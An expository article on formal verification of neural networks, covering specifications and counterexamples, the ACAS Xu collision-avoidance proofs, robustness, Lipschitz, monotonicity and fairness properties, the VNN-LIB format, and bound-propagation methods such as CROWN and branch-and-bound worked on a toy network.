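# Bounded input-output specifications of neural networks: what can be proved and what it says about harm

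## What it means to specify and prove a property of a neural network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input of a stated kind. It grew out of formal methods, an older field concerned with proving that programs and circuits do what their designers intended. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program always stops and always produces the factorial of its input. Turing could prove his program correct because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need the network.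 Researchers instead prove narrower properties, such as that a small change to a photograph does not change its label, or that an output stays under a limit.

For this purpose, a trained network is a function with fixed weights that turns a list of $n$ numbers (the brightness of each pixel, for example) into a list of $m$ numbers (a score for each possible label). It does so in layers. Each layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a simple non-linear function $f$, so it computes $f(Ax+b)$. A very common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

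A language model fits the same description, although its behaviour looks less fixed. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, runs the model again, and carries on until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of the answer $t_1 t_2 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

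$$\mu_p(t_1\dots t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i \mid p\,t_1\dots t_{i-1}).$$

Two runs on the same prompt can give different answers because each answer is sampled at random. Both runs use the same function to compute the probabilities, and a proof can be about that function.

### Specifications, counterexamples and certificates

A specification is an exact statement that for every input in a given region the output meets a given condition. In symbols, for a network $N$,

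$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad N(x) \text{ satisfies } C.$$

The set $X$ is the input region. The requirement $C$ is the output condition, usually a set of inequalities. A counterexample is an input in $X$ whose output violates $C$, and one counterexample refutes the specification.

Bollig's lecture notes contain a network small enough to try this on by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

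$$N(x_1,x_2)=0.07+0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1+0.2x_2)+0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1+1.13x_2)+0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1-1.03x_2).$$

As Bollig remarks, it is not clear from the weights what this network computes. The inputs (3, 2) give 3.049 and the inputs (4, 9) give 9.026, which suggests that the network returns roughly the larger of its two inputs. We can state this guess precisely as a specification whose input region is all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, and whose output condition is that the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.1. Both samples meet the output condition, but the specification is false because (10, 0) does not. There the middle ReLU switches off and the output is $0.07+0.792+9.991=10.853$, which is 0.853 more than the larger input.

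Loosening the tolerance to 0.9 makes the specification true, and the proof is short. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the lines where one of them switches cut the square of inputs into three pieces. On each piece the error is a linear function of the inputs, so it takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. The three pieces have only five distinct corners, where the errors range from −0.006 to 0.853, so the error stays within 0.9 for every pair of inputs in the square. Five evaluations are enough because linearity bounds the error at every other input. Without such an argument, even a million random evaluations would not prove the specification.

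A proof that a neural network has a specified property is called a certificate. The field now also uses the term for a bound that holds with a stated probability. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the general setup, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and answers yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, and some tools attach a certificate to a "yes". When a network is verified alone, the input region serves as the environment model.

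A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property one way or the other. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), the report on the field's annual competition, reproduces a description of one tool, PyRAT, as both sound and complete on ReLU networks. According to that description, the output bounds PyRAT calculates always contain the true outputs, and with enough time it always reaches a verdict.

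Some tools are unsound. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, samples points across the input region, searches from the most extreme results for worse ones, and reports that no counterexample exists if the range of outputs it found excludes a violation. Its author calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound, since the range found by sampling may be narrower than the real one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, includes some with planted counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding. Its designers wanted problems with a known right answer because, on most hard problems, nobody can tell whether a claimed proof is wrong if no tool has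 found a counterexample.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard first example in the field is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had worked mainly with a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit into certified avionics hardware, and they explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes.

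Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder ($\rho$, in feet); the angle to the intruder ($\theta$, in radians) and the intruder's heading ($\psi$), both measured relative to the aircraft's own heading; and the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder ($v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$, in feet per second). Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The lowest score marks the best action.

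Earlier certification work on the system simulated 1.5 million encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that such simulations cannot rule out faults in a network with continuous inputs, and they set out to prove ten properties instead. Two of them follow, where $y_{COC}$ is the clear-of-conflict score.

| | Distant, slow intruder | Head-on intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $\rho \ge 55947.691$ | $1500 \le \rho \le 1800$ |
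| Angle to intruder | any | $-0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06$ |
| Intruder's heading | any | $\psi \ge 3.10$ |
| Own speed | $v_{own} \ge 1145$ | $v_{own} \ge 980$ |
| Intruder's speed | $v_{int} \le 60$ | $v_{int} \ge 960$ |
| Output condition | $y_{COC} \le 1500$ | $y_{COC}$ is greater than at least one other score |
| Result | proved for 41 of 45 networks, no verdict on 4 | proved for all 42 networks tested |

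The property in the left-hand column is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower than the aircraft. The property in the right-hand column is that the network never ranks "clear of conflict" as the best action if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Katz and colleagues did not test this second property on the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away.

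The method behind these results, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Treating each ReLU's "on" and "off" states as separate cases would produce up to $2^{300}$ cases for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs. Reluplex instead lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations, and splits a ReLU into cases only when it keeps needing repair. Katz and colleagues prove the procedure sound and complete, but their implementation uses rounded floating-point arithmetic, and they do not claim guaranteed soundness for it. They also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so some instances will probably always be slow. The distant-intruder proofs took about four and a half days of computing, and the head-on proofs took just under eight hours.

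A third property covered the same distant-intruder region and required that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score, which marks the worst option. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so the specification was at fault. A different counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the team planned to fix by retraining.

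In the head-on property, two aircraft flying at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close 1,800 feet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees per second that begins at that moment will hardly help. The proof rules out a bad advisory at a single decision, but it doesn't establish whether the aircraft will collide. That depends on the earlier advisories and on the combined effect of the whole series over many steps.

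### From a score to a harm

According to Katz and colleagues, specialised tools before 2017 could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex raised the limit by about an order of magnitude, and researchers have held a verification competition every year since 2020. The 2026 competition again included the ACAS Xu properties, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds for each, as well as problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool came second. AI safety researchers became interested later and had larger aims. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building powerful AI to provably satisfy requirements set by humans is the only path that guarantees safe control of it. A year later, Dalrymple, Skalse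 and colleagues (2024) proposed a programme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier to prove that the AI system meets the specification. They argued partly from the weakness of testing, noting that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release although OpenAI had evaluated it over several months.

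These larger aims are harder to specify formally than the property in the aviation example. "The score for this advisory stays below 1500" can be written as an inequality that a program can try to prove, but "This answer will not help someone hurt others" has no such form. A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and nobody knows which inequalities between those probabilities would amount to harmlessness. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, but they point to theoretical proposals for both. Wadhwa and colleagues write more bluntly that properties such as harmfulness "have no complete formal specification". Their verifier calculates sound bounds on the probability that a model's answer passes a check, which is a fixed program that reads the answer and returns pass or fail. They say that the resulting guarantee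 is relative to the check.

Semantic harm is harm that depends on what an output means, to whom and in what circumstances, and not only on its numerical form. For example, a clear account of how a common lock fails is useful to both a locksmith and a burglar, and the text is the same string of tokens in both cases. The relevance gap is the difference between what a certificate proves and the harm that people want excluded, and it can be wide even when the proof is flawless. The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* makes a related point about agents built on language models: "Formal verification is only as sound as its specification."

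The gap between a formal property and the harm it is meant to prevent is sometimes narrow. Seshia and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose software has to tell people from other objects, and they doubt that anyone can write a good specification for that recognition module. They suggest specifying instead that the whole car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This property is easy to state mathematically, though proving it would still require a model of the traffic around the car. It also comes very close to describing the harm itself, since a car that keeps its distance from everything while moving does not run anyone over. It is much harder to say what would correspond to minimum distance for a model that answers questions in prose.

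## Writing the property: robustness, Lipschitz bounds, monotonicity and output ranges

A minimum distance works as a specification because it is a number and because everyone agrees on what it measures. The properties that researchers usually prove about neural networks are numerical too, but what they measure is often less obvious. A network small enough to work through by hand makes them easier to compare. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

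$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever $y$ is above 1. The ReLUs switch on or off along lines that divide the square of inputs into four pieces, and the output has a simple formula on each piece.

| Part of the square | ReLUs switched on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Right: $x_1 \ge \lvert x_2\rvert$ | both | $y=2x_1$ |
| Top: $x_2 \ge \lvert x_1\rvert$ | $h_1$ | $y=x_1+x_2$ |
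| Bottom: $x_2 \le -\lvert x_1\rvert$ | $h_2$ | $y=x_1-x_2$ |
| Left: $x_1 \le -\lvert x_2\rvert$ | neither | $y=0$ |

### Properties of a single run

Local robustness is the property that the network's decision does not change anywhere within a stated distance of a given input. If $f(x)$ is the decision, $x_0$ the given input and $\varepsilon$ the distance, then

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(x_0).$$

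The double bars denote a measure of distance. The Euclidean distance makes the input region a ball, while the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single input, makes it a box. At the origin the toy network's output is 0 and the alarm is silent. The nearest point where the output reaches 1 is (0.5, 0), so the decision at the origin is robust to radius 0.5 under either measure. At (0.51, 0) the output is 1.02 and the alarm sounds.

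Image classifiers are the usual application. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark with two small vision transformers that correctly label about 60 per cent of the photographs in a standard test set. The task is to prove that the network gives a photograph the same label under any change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value. The formula compares the network's answers only with its own answer at $x_0$, so a classifier that labels a dog as a cat throughout the box is locally robust there.

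The formula also leaves out the classifier's confidence. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, show a photograph that a network labels "horse" with 86 per cent confidence. After a small change to the pixels, the top label is "deer" at 24 per cent, with "horse" at 20. This is a failure under standard robustness. Their relaxed version allows a wrong label if its confidence is below a chosen threshold, so with a threshold of 80 per cent the network passes on this photograph. Their strong version requires the confidence to stay high even when the label doesn't change. This version fails on a picture of a ship where the confidence in "ship" drops from 96 to 22 per cent.

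Confidence is hard to put into a specification because classifiers compute it with exponentials, and most verifiers work with linear inequalities. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace the threshold $\tau$ with a required gap between the two highest scores:

$$\delta=-\ln\!\left(\frac{100}{\tau}-1\right).$$

For a threshold of 80 per cent, the gap is about 1.39. If a verifier proves that no wrong label ever leads by that much, then the network never assigns a wrong label more than 80 per cent confidence. But with ten labels, a wrong label that does lead by that much may have a confidence as low as about 31 per cent, so a network can fail the linear version and still meet the property its designers wanted.

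An output range is an interval that contains every output the network can give on an input region:

$$\text{for all } x\in X:\quad l\le N(x)\le u.$$

The toy network's output range over its whole square is [0, 2]. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from adaptive cruise control, the software that sets a car's acceleration according to the traffic ahead. The network's inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between them. The output condition requires the acceleration to stay between −3 and 1, the limits of the production system that the network imitates. A network that always returned an acceleration of 1 would satisfy this property, even when the car in front was a metre away.

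An if-then rule avoids this problem by attaching an output condition $Q$ to a condition $P$ on the inputs:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,N(x)).$$

For the cruise controller, a useful rule might require a negative acceleration whenever the distance is short and shrinking. The toy network satisfies the rule that if $x_1$ is at least 0.6, then $y$ is at least 1.2, so the alarm always sounds in that part of the square. Both ACAS Xu properties proved in 2017 have this form.

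### Properties that compare two runs

A single bad input refutes any of the properties above. Local robustness is one of them because the network's output at $x_0$ can be computed beforehand. Other properties can be refuted only by comparing the same network's outputs on two or more inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023) call these hyperproperties in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*.

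A Lipschitz bound is a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input:

$$\text{for all } x,x':\quad \lVert N(x)-N(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The toy network is steepest on the right-hand piece, where $y=2x_1$, so its smallest Lipschitz bound is 2. As Boetius and Leue note, many kinds of network always have some finite bound, so only its size matters. A small bound is useful because dividing the distance between the output and the alarm threshold by $L$ gives a robustness radius for every input. At the origin this radius is 1/2, which is exactly right. At (−1, 0) the output is also 0, so the radius is again 1/2, although the nearest inputs that set off the alarm are about 1.41 away. The radius is too small there because $L$ reflects the steepest slope anywhere in the square, while the network is flat around that point.

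Monotonicity is the property that raising a chosen input never lowers the output, with all the other inputs held fixed. For the first input of the toy network it reads

$$x_1\le x_1' \text{ and } x_2=x_2' \;\Rightarrow\; y\le y'.$$

This is true, since none of the four formulas falls as $x_1$ rises. The same property is false for $x_2$, because moving from (0, −1) to (0, 0) raises $x_2$ and lowers the output from 1 to 0. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives the example of a bank whose network should not reject one applicant and accept another who is identical except for a lower income. Kaulen and colleagues list a more technical use in databases, where a network estimates how many records a query will return and a larger input must produce a larger estimate.

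Global robustness extends the idea of local robustness to all inputs, but the obvious way of writing it fails. Suppose that any two inputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other must receive the same decision. One can get from any input to any other in steps shorter than $\delta$, and the decision may not change at any step, so it must be the same everywhere. Boetius and Leue describe two repairs. The first allows the output scores of neighbouring inputs to differ by a stated amount. The second gives the classifier an extra answer, written $\bot$, with which it abstains:

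$$\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(x') \text{ or } f(x)=\bot \text{ or } f(x')=\bot.$$

The toy network can meet this condition for $\delta=0.1$. The Lipschitz bound implies that two inputs that close together have outputs at most 0.2 apart. Suppose the alarm sounds when $y$ is above 1.1 and stays silent when $y$ is at most 0.9, and the system abstains in between. Two inputs then get opposite answers only if their outputs are more than 0.2 apart, which is impossible for neighbouring inputs. The drawback is that the system abstains on 7.5 per cent of the square.

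Of the many definitions of fairness, the simplest to check is dependency fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, receive the same decision. Suppose $x_2$ is the protected attribute in the toy network. The network is fair if the two groups are coded as −1 and 1, because changing the sign of $x_2$ only swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$. Coding them as 0 and 1 makes the network unfair. At $x_1=0.2$, the first group then gets an output of 0.4 and the second gets 1.2, so only the second sets off the alarm. Seshia and colleagues also discuss definitions that apply to a whole population, such as demographic parity, which requires the probability of a given decision to be the same for every group. No single pair of people can violate such a property, and stating it requires a probability distribution over applicants.

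Boetius and Leue show how a verifier built to check single runs of a network can check a property that compares two runs. For monotonicity in $x_1$, they would place two copies of the network side by side, add hand-built layers in front that generate a pair of inputs ordered by $x_1$, and add a layer behind that computes the difference between the outputs, $y'-y$. This forms one larger network, and the original is monotone exactly when the larger network's output is never negative. The added layers are exact, since a ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers as $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$. Boetius and Leue did not test the method, but they cite specialised tools that had recently verified global properties on which the verifiers of 2017 had failed.

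### What the formulas leave out

Each of these properties is exact because it is purely arithmetic. The input region is a box, a ball, or a set of pairs defined by a few comparisons, so anyone can check whether an input belongs to it. The output condition is a few inequalities. Neither part depends on what the inputs represent. Suppose the toy network's inputs came from a text message and $y$ were a score for how dangerous the message is. The range would still be [0, 2] and the Lipschitz bound would still be 2, and both proofs would hold even if the score had nothing to do with danger.

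One way to bring the content back in is to specify the whole system, as with the car that keeps its distance. For the network itself, Seshia and colleagues propose a property they call semantic robustness. It starts from descriptions of scenes, with the positions of cars and pedestrians for example, and a procedure $R$ that turns a description $s$ into an image:

$$\text{for all } s,s':\quad s\approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s))\approx f(R(s')).$$

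Robustness can also be defined over scenes instead of pixels, so that two images count as close when they show similar scenes, even if most of their pixels differ. This better matches what people care about, but someone has to define the space of scenes, the similarity between them and the rendering procedure. Seshia and colleagues described the work on this as very preliminary.

### The VNN-LIB format

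Researchers give a verifier the specification in a common format called VNN-LIB and the network in a separate file. A query describes a counterexample, and the verifier searches for one. The following query, written in VNN-LIB 2.0, tests the toy network's robustness at the origin. Indices start at zero, so `X[0]` is $x_1$.

```
(declare-network alarm
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
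(assert (>= X[0] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.5))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The first four assertions define the box, and the last negates the output condition. If no input satisfies all five, the verifier has proved the property.

Version 1.0 of the format allowed one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users comparing two networks, or two runs of one network, first had to merge them into a single file. The verifier then checked a different file from the ones people deployed. Kaulen and colleagues describe a similar workaround in a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, where the permitted output depended on the input. The benchmark's designers added a connection that copied the inputs into the output so that the specification could refer to both.

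Researchers disagree about what version 1.0 permits. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write that it accepts only lists of linear constraints that must all hold, while Afzal and colleagues write that it accepts any combination of "and" and "or". They probably disagree because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and, according to Roy and colleagues, different verifiers implemented incompatible variants of it.

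Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It has a precise grammar, and it allows several networks, several copies of one network, and conditions on values inside a network. Monotonicity in $x_1$ is now easy to write. One declares a second copy of the network with input `C` and output `D`, calls the first copy's input and output `A` and `B`, restricts both inputs to the square, and adds three assertions:

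```
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The language still consists of addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". It has no exponentials or trigonometric functions, and it cannot express demographic parity because it has no probabilities. A specification can refer to the content of an image or a text only through numbers, such as the score a second network gives that content. A specification that uses such a score is only as good as the second network.

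### Two industrial specifications

Two benchmarks from the 2025 competition show what engineers write when they know what their inputs mean. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken during flight. Airlines could use such estimates to replace a part when it wears out instead of on a fixed schedule. There are three networks, each with 400 to 800 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the company's description of the three kinds of property to be proved:

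- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by between 5 and 40 per cent.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent from a recorded reading.
- If-then: the estimate lies in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

The monotonicity property is local, so it is weaker than monotonicity over all inputs. In the toy network, raising $x_2$ from the origin never takes the output below its starting value of 0, but raising $x_2$ from −1 to 0 lowers the output. The old single-run format is sufficient for the local property because the estimate for the recorded reading is a known number, and the verifier only has to compare the estimate for each shifted reading with that number. The robustness property is also limited, because it allows at most 16 inputs to change, no more than 4 per cent of the total.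 It does not cover a fault that shifts every sensor slightly.

The other benchmark, ml4acopf, comes from a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. It concerns AC optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. Grid operators have to solve this problem repeatedly, and a network can predict the answer faster than a conventional solver can calculate it. The prediction is only useful if it obeys the grid's constraints. The specification covers four of these: power must balance at every junction, and line flows, generator outputs and voltages must stay within their limits. The input region contains small changes to a demand pattern known to have a workable solution, and the output condition limits the worst violation of each constraint.

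Checking the constraints requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the designers built the power equations into the network as extra layers. These layers output the size of each violation, and the specification only has to refer to those sizes. This is about as close as a bounded property comes to the harm itself, since an overloaded line is what an operator fears. The weakness is that the designers adjusted the size of the demand changes and the permitted violation by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. That suits a competition between verifiers, but a proof at such a threshold does not show that the grid could tolerate a violation of that size. The designers also acknowledge that their changes to demand do not exactly match physical laws.

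### Mistakes in the writing

A verifier checks the formula it is given, and that formula can contain errors that a proof does not reveal. The simplest is a typo. In the cruise-control example from Demarchi and colleagues, the formula limits the acceleration to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives the range as −1 to 3. A network that outputs an acceleration of −2 satisfies the formula but violates the range in the sentence.

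A specification is vacuous if it holds for reasons that have nothing to do with the network's quality. One cause is an empty input region. If a specification for the toy network requires $x_1\ge 0.8$ and $x_1+x_2\le -0.5$, then $x_2$ must be −1.3 or lower, which is outside the square. With no inputs, there can be no counterexample, so a verifier will report a proof of any output condition, including $y\ge 1000$. One can catch this by running the query again without its output condition. If the verifier still finds no input, the region is empty. Other vacuous specifications are harder to notice. A classifier that always abstains meets the condition for global robustness. Boetius and Leue point out that one can satisfy dependency fairness by withholding the protected attribute from the network, which is known not to be enough for fairness in practice. Other inputs, such as an address, may carry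 much of the same information.

Other specifications are too strong for any useful network to satisfy, such as global robustness without abstention. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity seems to have this fault. It covers every pair of inputs in which the chosen coordinate is at least as high in one as in the other, but neither the formula nor the hand-built layers that generate the pairs require the remaining coordinates to be equal. Two inputs that agree on the chosen coordinate must then have equal outputs, since the rule applies to them in both directions, so the output can depend only on that coordinate. The toy network fails the rising version of this formula even though its output never falls when $x_1$ alone rises. From (0, 1) to (0.1, 0), $x_1$ rises and the output drops from 1 to 0.2, but only because $x_2$ also changes. The missing condition, that the remaining coordinates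 are equal, is the second of the three assertions in the query above.

A specification can also be correct and satisfiable but too narrow to matter. Boetius and Leue make this criticism of local robustness in general. Researchers prove local robustness in small regions around known inputs. These regions cover very little of the input space, and a deployed network will very probably receive inputs outside all of them.

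### Why local robustness dominates

Alberti and colleagues argued in 2025 that verification research still centres on local robustness, despite proposals for fairness constraints and other higher-level properties. They gave two reasons. For inputs such as images or text, it is often impractical or impossible to write down what the network should compute, whereas specifying local robustness takes only an example and a radius. The VNN-LIB format was also developed around local robustness and could express little else. Their platform, CAISAR, lets users write richer properties and translates them for nine existing verification tools. One of their examples requires the outputs of two networks to differ by no more than 0.125 on every valid input.

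Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has since removed much of the second obstacle. Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to supporting the new version. The first obstacle remains for images and text, and a better format cannot remove it. Collins Aerospace could specify monotonicity because its engineers know whether a sensor reading should rise or fall as a part wears out, but nobody can say whether a single pixel's value should rise or fall as a picture comes to look more like a cat.

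## Proving the property by calculating bounds

Most verifiers prove a property by calculating bounds, which are limits that the network's values cannot cross for any input in the region. Tighter bounds tend to take longer to compute. The toy network shows this trade-off well because we already know that its true output range over the square is 0 to 2.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation runs the network on ranges instead of numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $z=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$ and each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The largest possible $z$ takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight:

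$$z\le b+\sum_{w_j>0}w_ju_j+\sum_{w_j<0}w_jl_j.$$

Swapping the ends gives the lower limit. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the range of its output.

In the toy network both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in [0, 2], so their sum $y$ lies in [0, 4]. The upper limit of 4 is correct but loose, since the true maximum is 2. Intervals don't capture how the two neurons depend on the same inputs. Here $h_1$ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and $h_2$ only at (1, −1), so they never reach it together. In a deep network this slack usually grows from layer to layer.

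The method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network and can be quite accurate on small regions. If $x_1$ lies in [0.65, 0.75] and $x_2$ in [−0.05, 0.05], both ReLUs must be on. Intervals then give a range of [1.2, 1.6] for $y$, which proves that the alarm sounds throughout the region. The true range is [1.3, 1.5]. Developers can also train a network so that its interval bounds are tight. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that includes such networks, which its designers proposed because a single proof can otherwise take days.

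### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves some of the link between neurons by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The ReLU is then undecided, since it may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

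The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, and the graph never rises above it. A decided ReLU needs no relaxation because a single formula, either $z$ or 0, gives its output on the whole region.

Both ReLUs in the toy network have $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so the upper line is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le z/2+1$. Adding the two bounds gives

$$y\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

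The $x_2$ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The remaining slack comes from the line. At (1, 0), for example, both ReLUs return 1 but the line allows 1.5.

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks. It starts from the output and replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines. It then substitutes the formulas of the previous layer and continues backwards until the bound is a linear formula in the inputs. A linear formula is easy to maximize over a box, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger. The limits $l$ and $u$ for each ReLU come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

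The best slope for the lower line depends on the region. On the whole square, $\alpha=0$ gives the exact bound $y\ge 0$, while $\alpha=1$ gives only $y\ge 2x_1\ge -2$. But $\alpha=1$ is better for proving that $y$ is at least 1.2 whenever $x_1$ is at least 0.6, because it gives $y\ge 2x_1\ge 1.2$, while $\alpha=0$ still gives only $y\ge 0$. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can leave the bound loose but can't lead to a false proof.

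### Branch-and-bound

If the bound is still too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting an undecided ReLU gives one case where it is on and outputs $z$, and another where it is off and outputs 0.

Suppose we want to prove that $y\le 2$ on the square. If $h_1$ is off, then $y=h_2\le 2$. If $h_1$ is on, the relaxation of $h_2$ still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits $h_2$ as well. With both ReLUs on, $y=2x_1\le 2$. With only $h_1$ on, $y=x_1+x_2\le 2$. The bound holds in every case, and 2 is the exact maximum because the input (1, 0) reaches it. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but the proof needed only three cases because the verifier didn't have to split $h_2$ when $h_1$ was off.

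The verifier should also use the assumptions that define each case. With both ReLUs on, $y=2x_1$, which has a lowest value of −2 on the square. But this case assumes that $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are not negative. Subtracting both from $2x_1$ leaves 0, so $y\ge 0$. A method called β-CROWN uses such assumptions by multiplying each one by a non-negative number, β, and searching for the multipliers that give the best bound. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, runs these calculations for many cases at once on graphics processors.

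A verifier can split the input region instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the tool for control systems, describes dividing the region into small pieces until the linear bounds are tight enough. Cutting the toy square into four quarters lowers the bound from 3 to 2.5, and cutting each quarter into four lowers it to 2.25. Each further round halves the excess over 2, so the verifier can eventually prove $y\le 2.01$ but can never prove $y\le 2$. Splitting the ReLUs gives the exact answer because nothing remains to approximate once every ReLU is decided.

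| Claim about the toy network | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Branch-and-bound on ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y\le 4$ on the square | proved | proved | proved |
| $y\le 3$ on the square | no verdict | proved | proved |
| $y\le 2$ on the square | no verdict | no verdict | proved |
| $y\le 1.9$ on the square | no verdict | no verdict | refuted by (1, 0) |
| $y\ge 1.2$ when $x_1\ge 0.6$ | no verdict | proved | proved |

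The three methods differ in the same way in the robustness radius they certify around the origin. The alarm is silent while $y$ is at most 1. If both inputs change by up to $r$, the methods bound $y$ by $4r$, $3r$ and $2r$, so they certify radii of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5 for the same network. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose.

### Why exact proofs can take so long

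Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so twenty give about a million cases and thirty give about a billion. Branch-and-bound usually settles many cases early, but there is strong reason to think no method can avoid rapid growth on every network.

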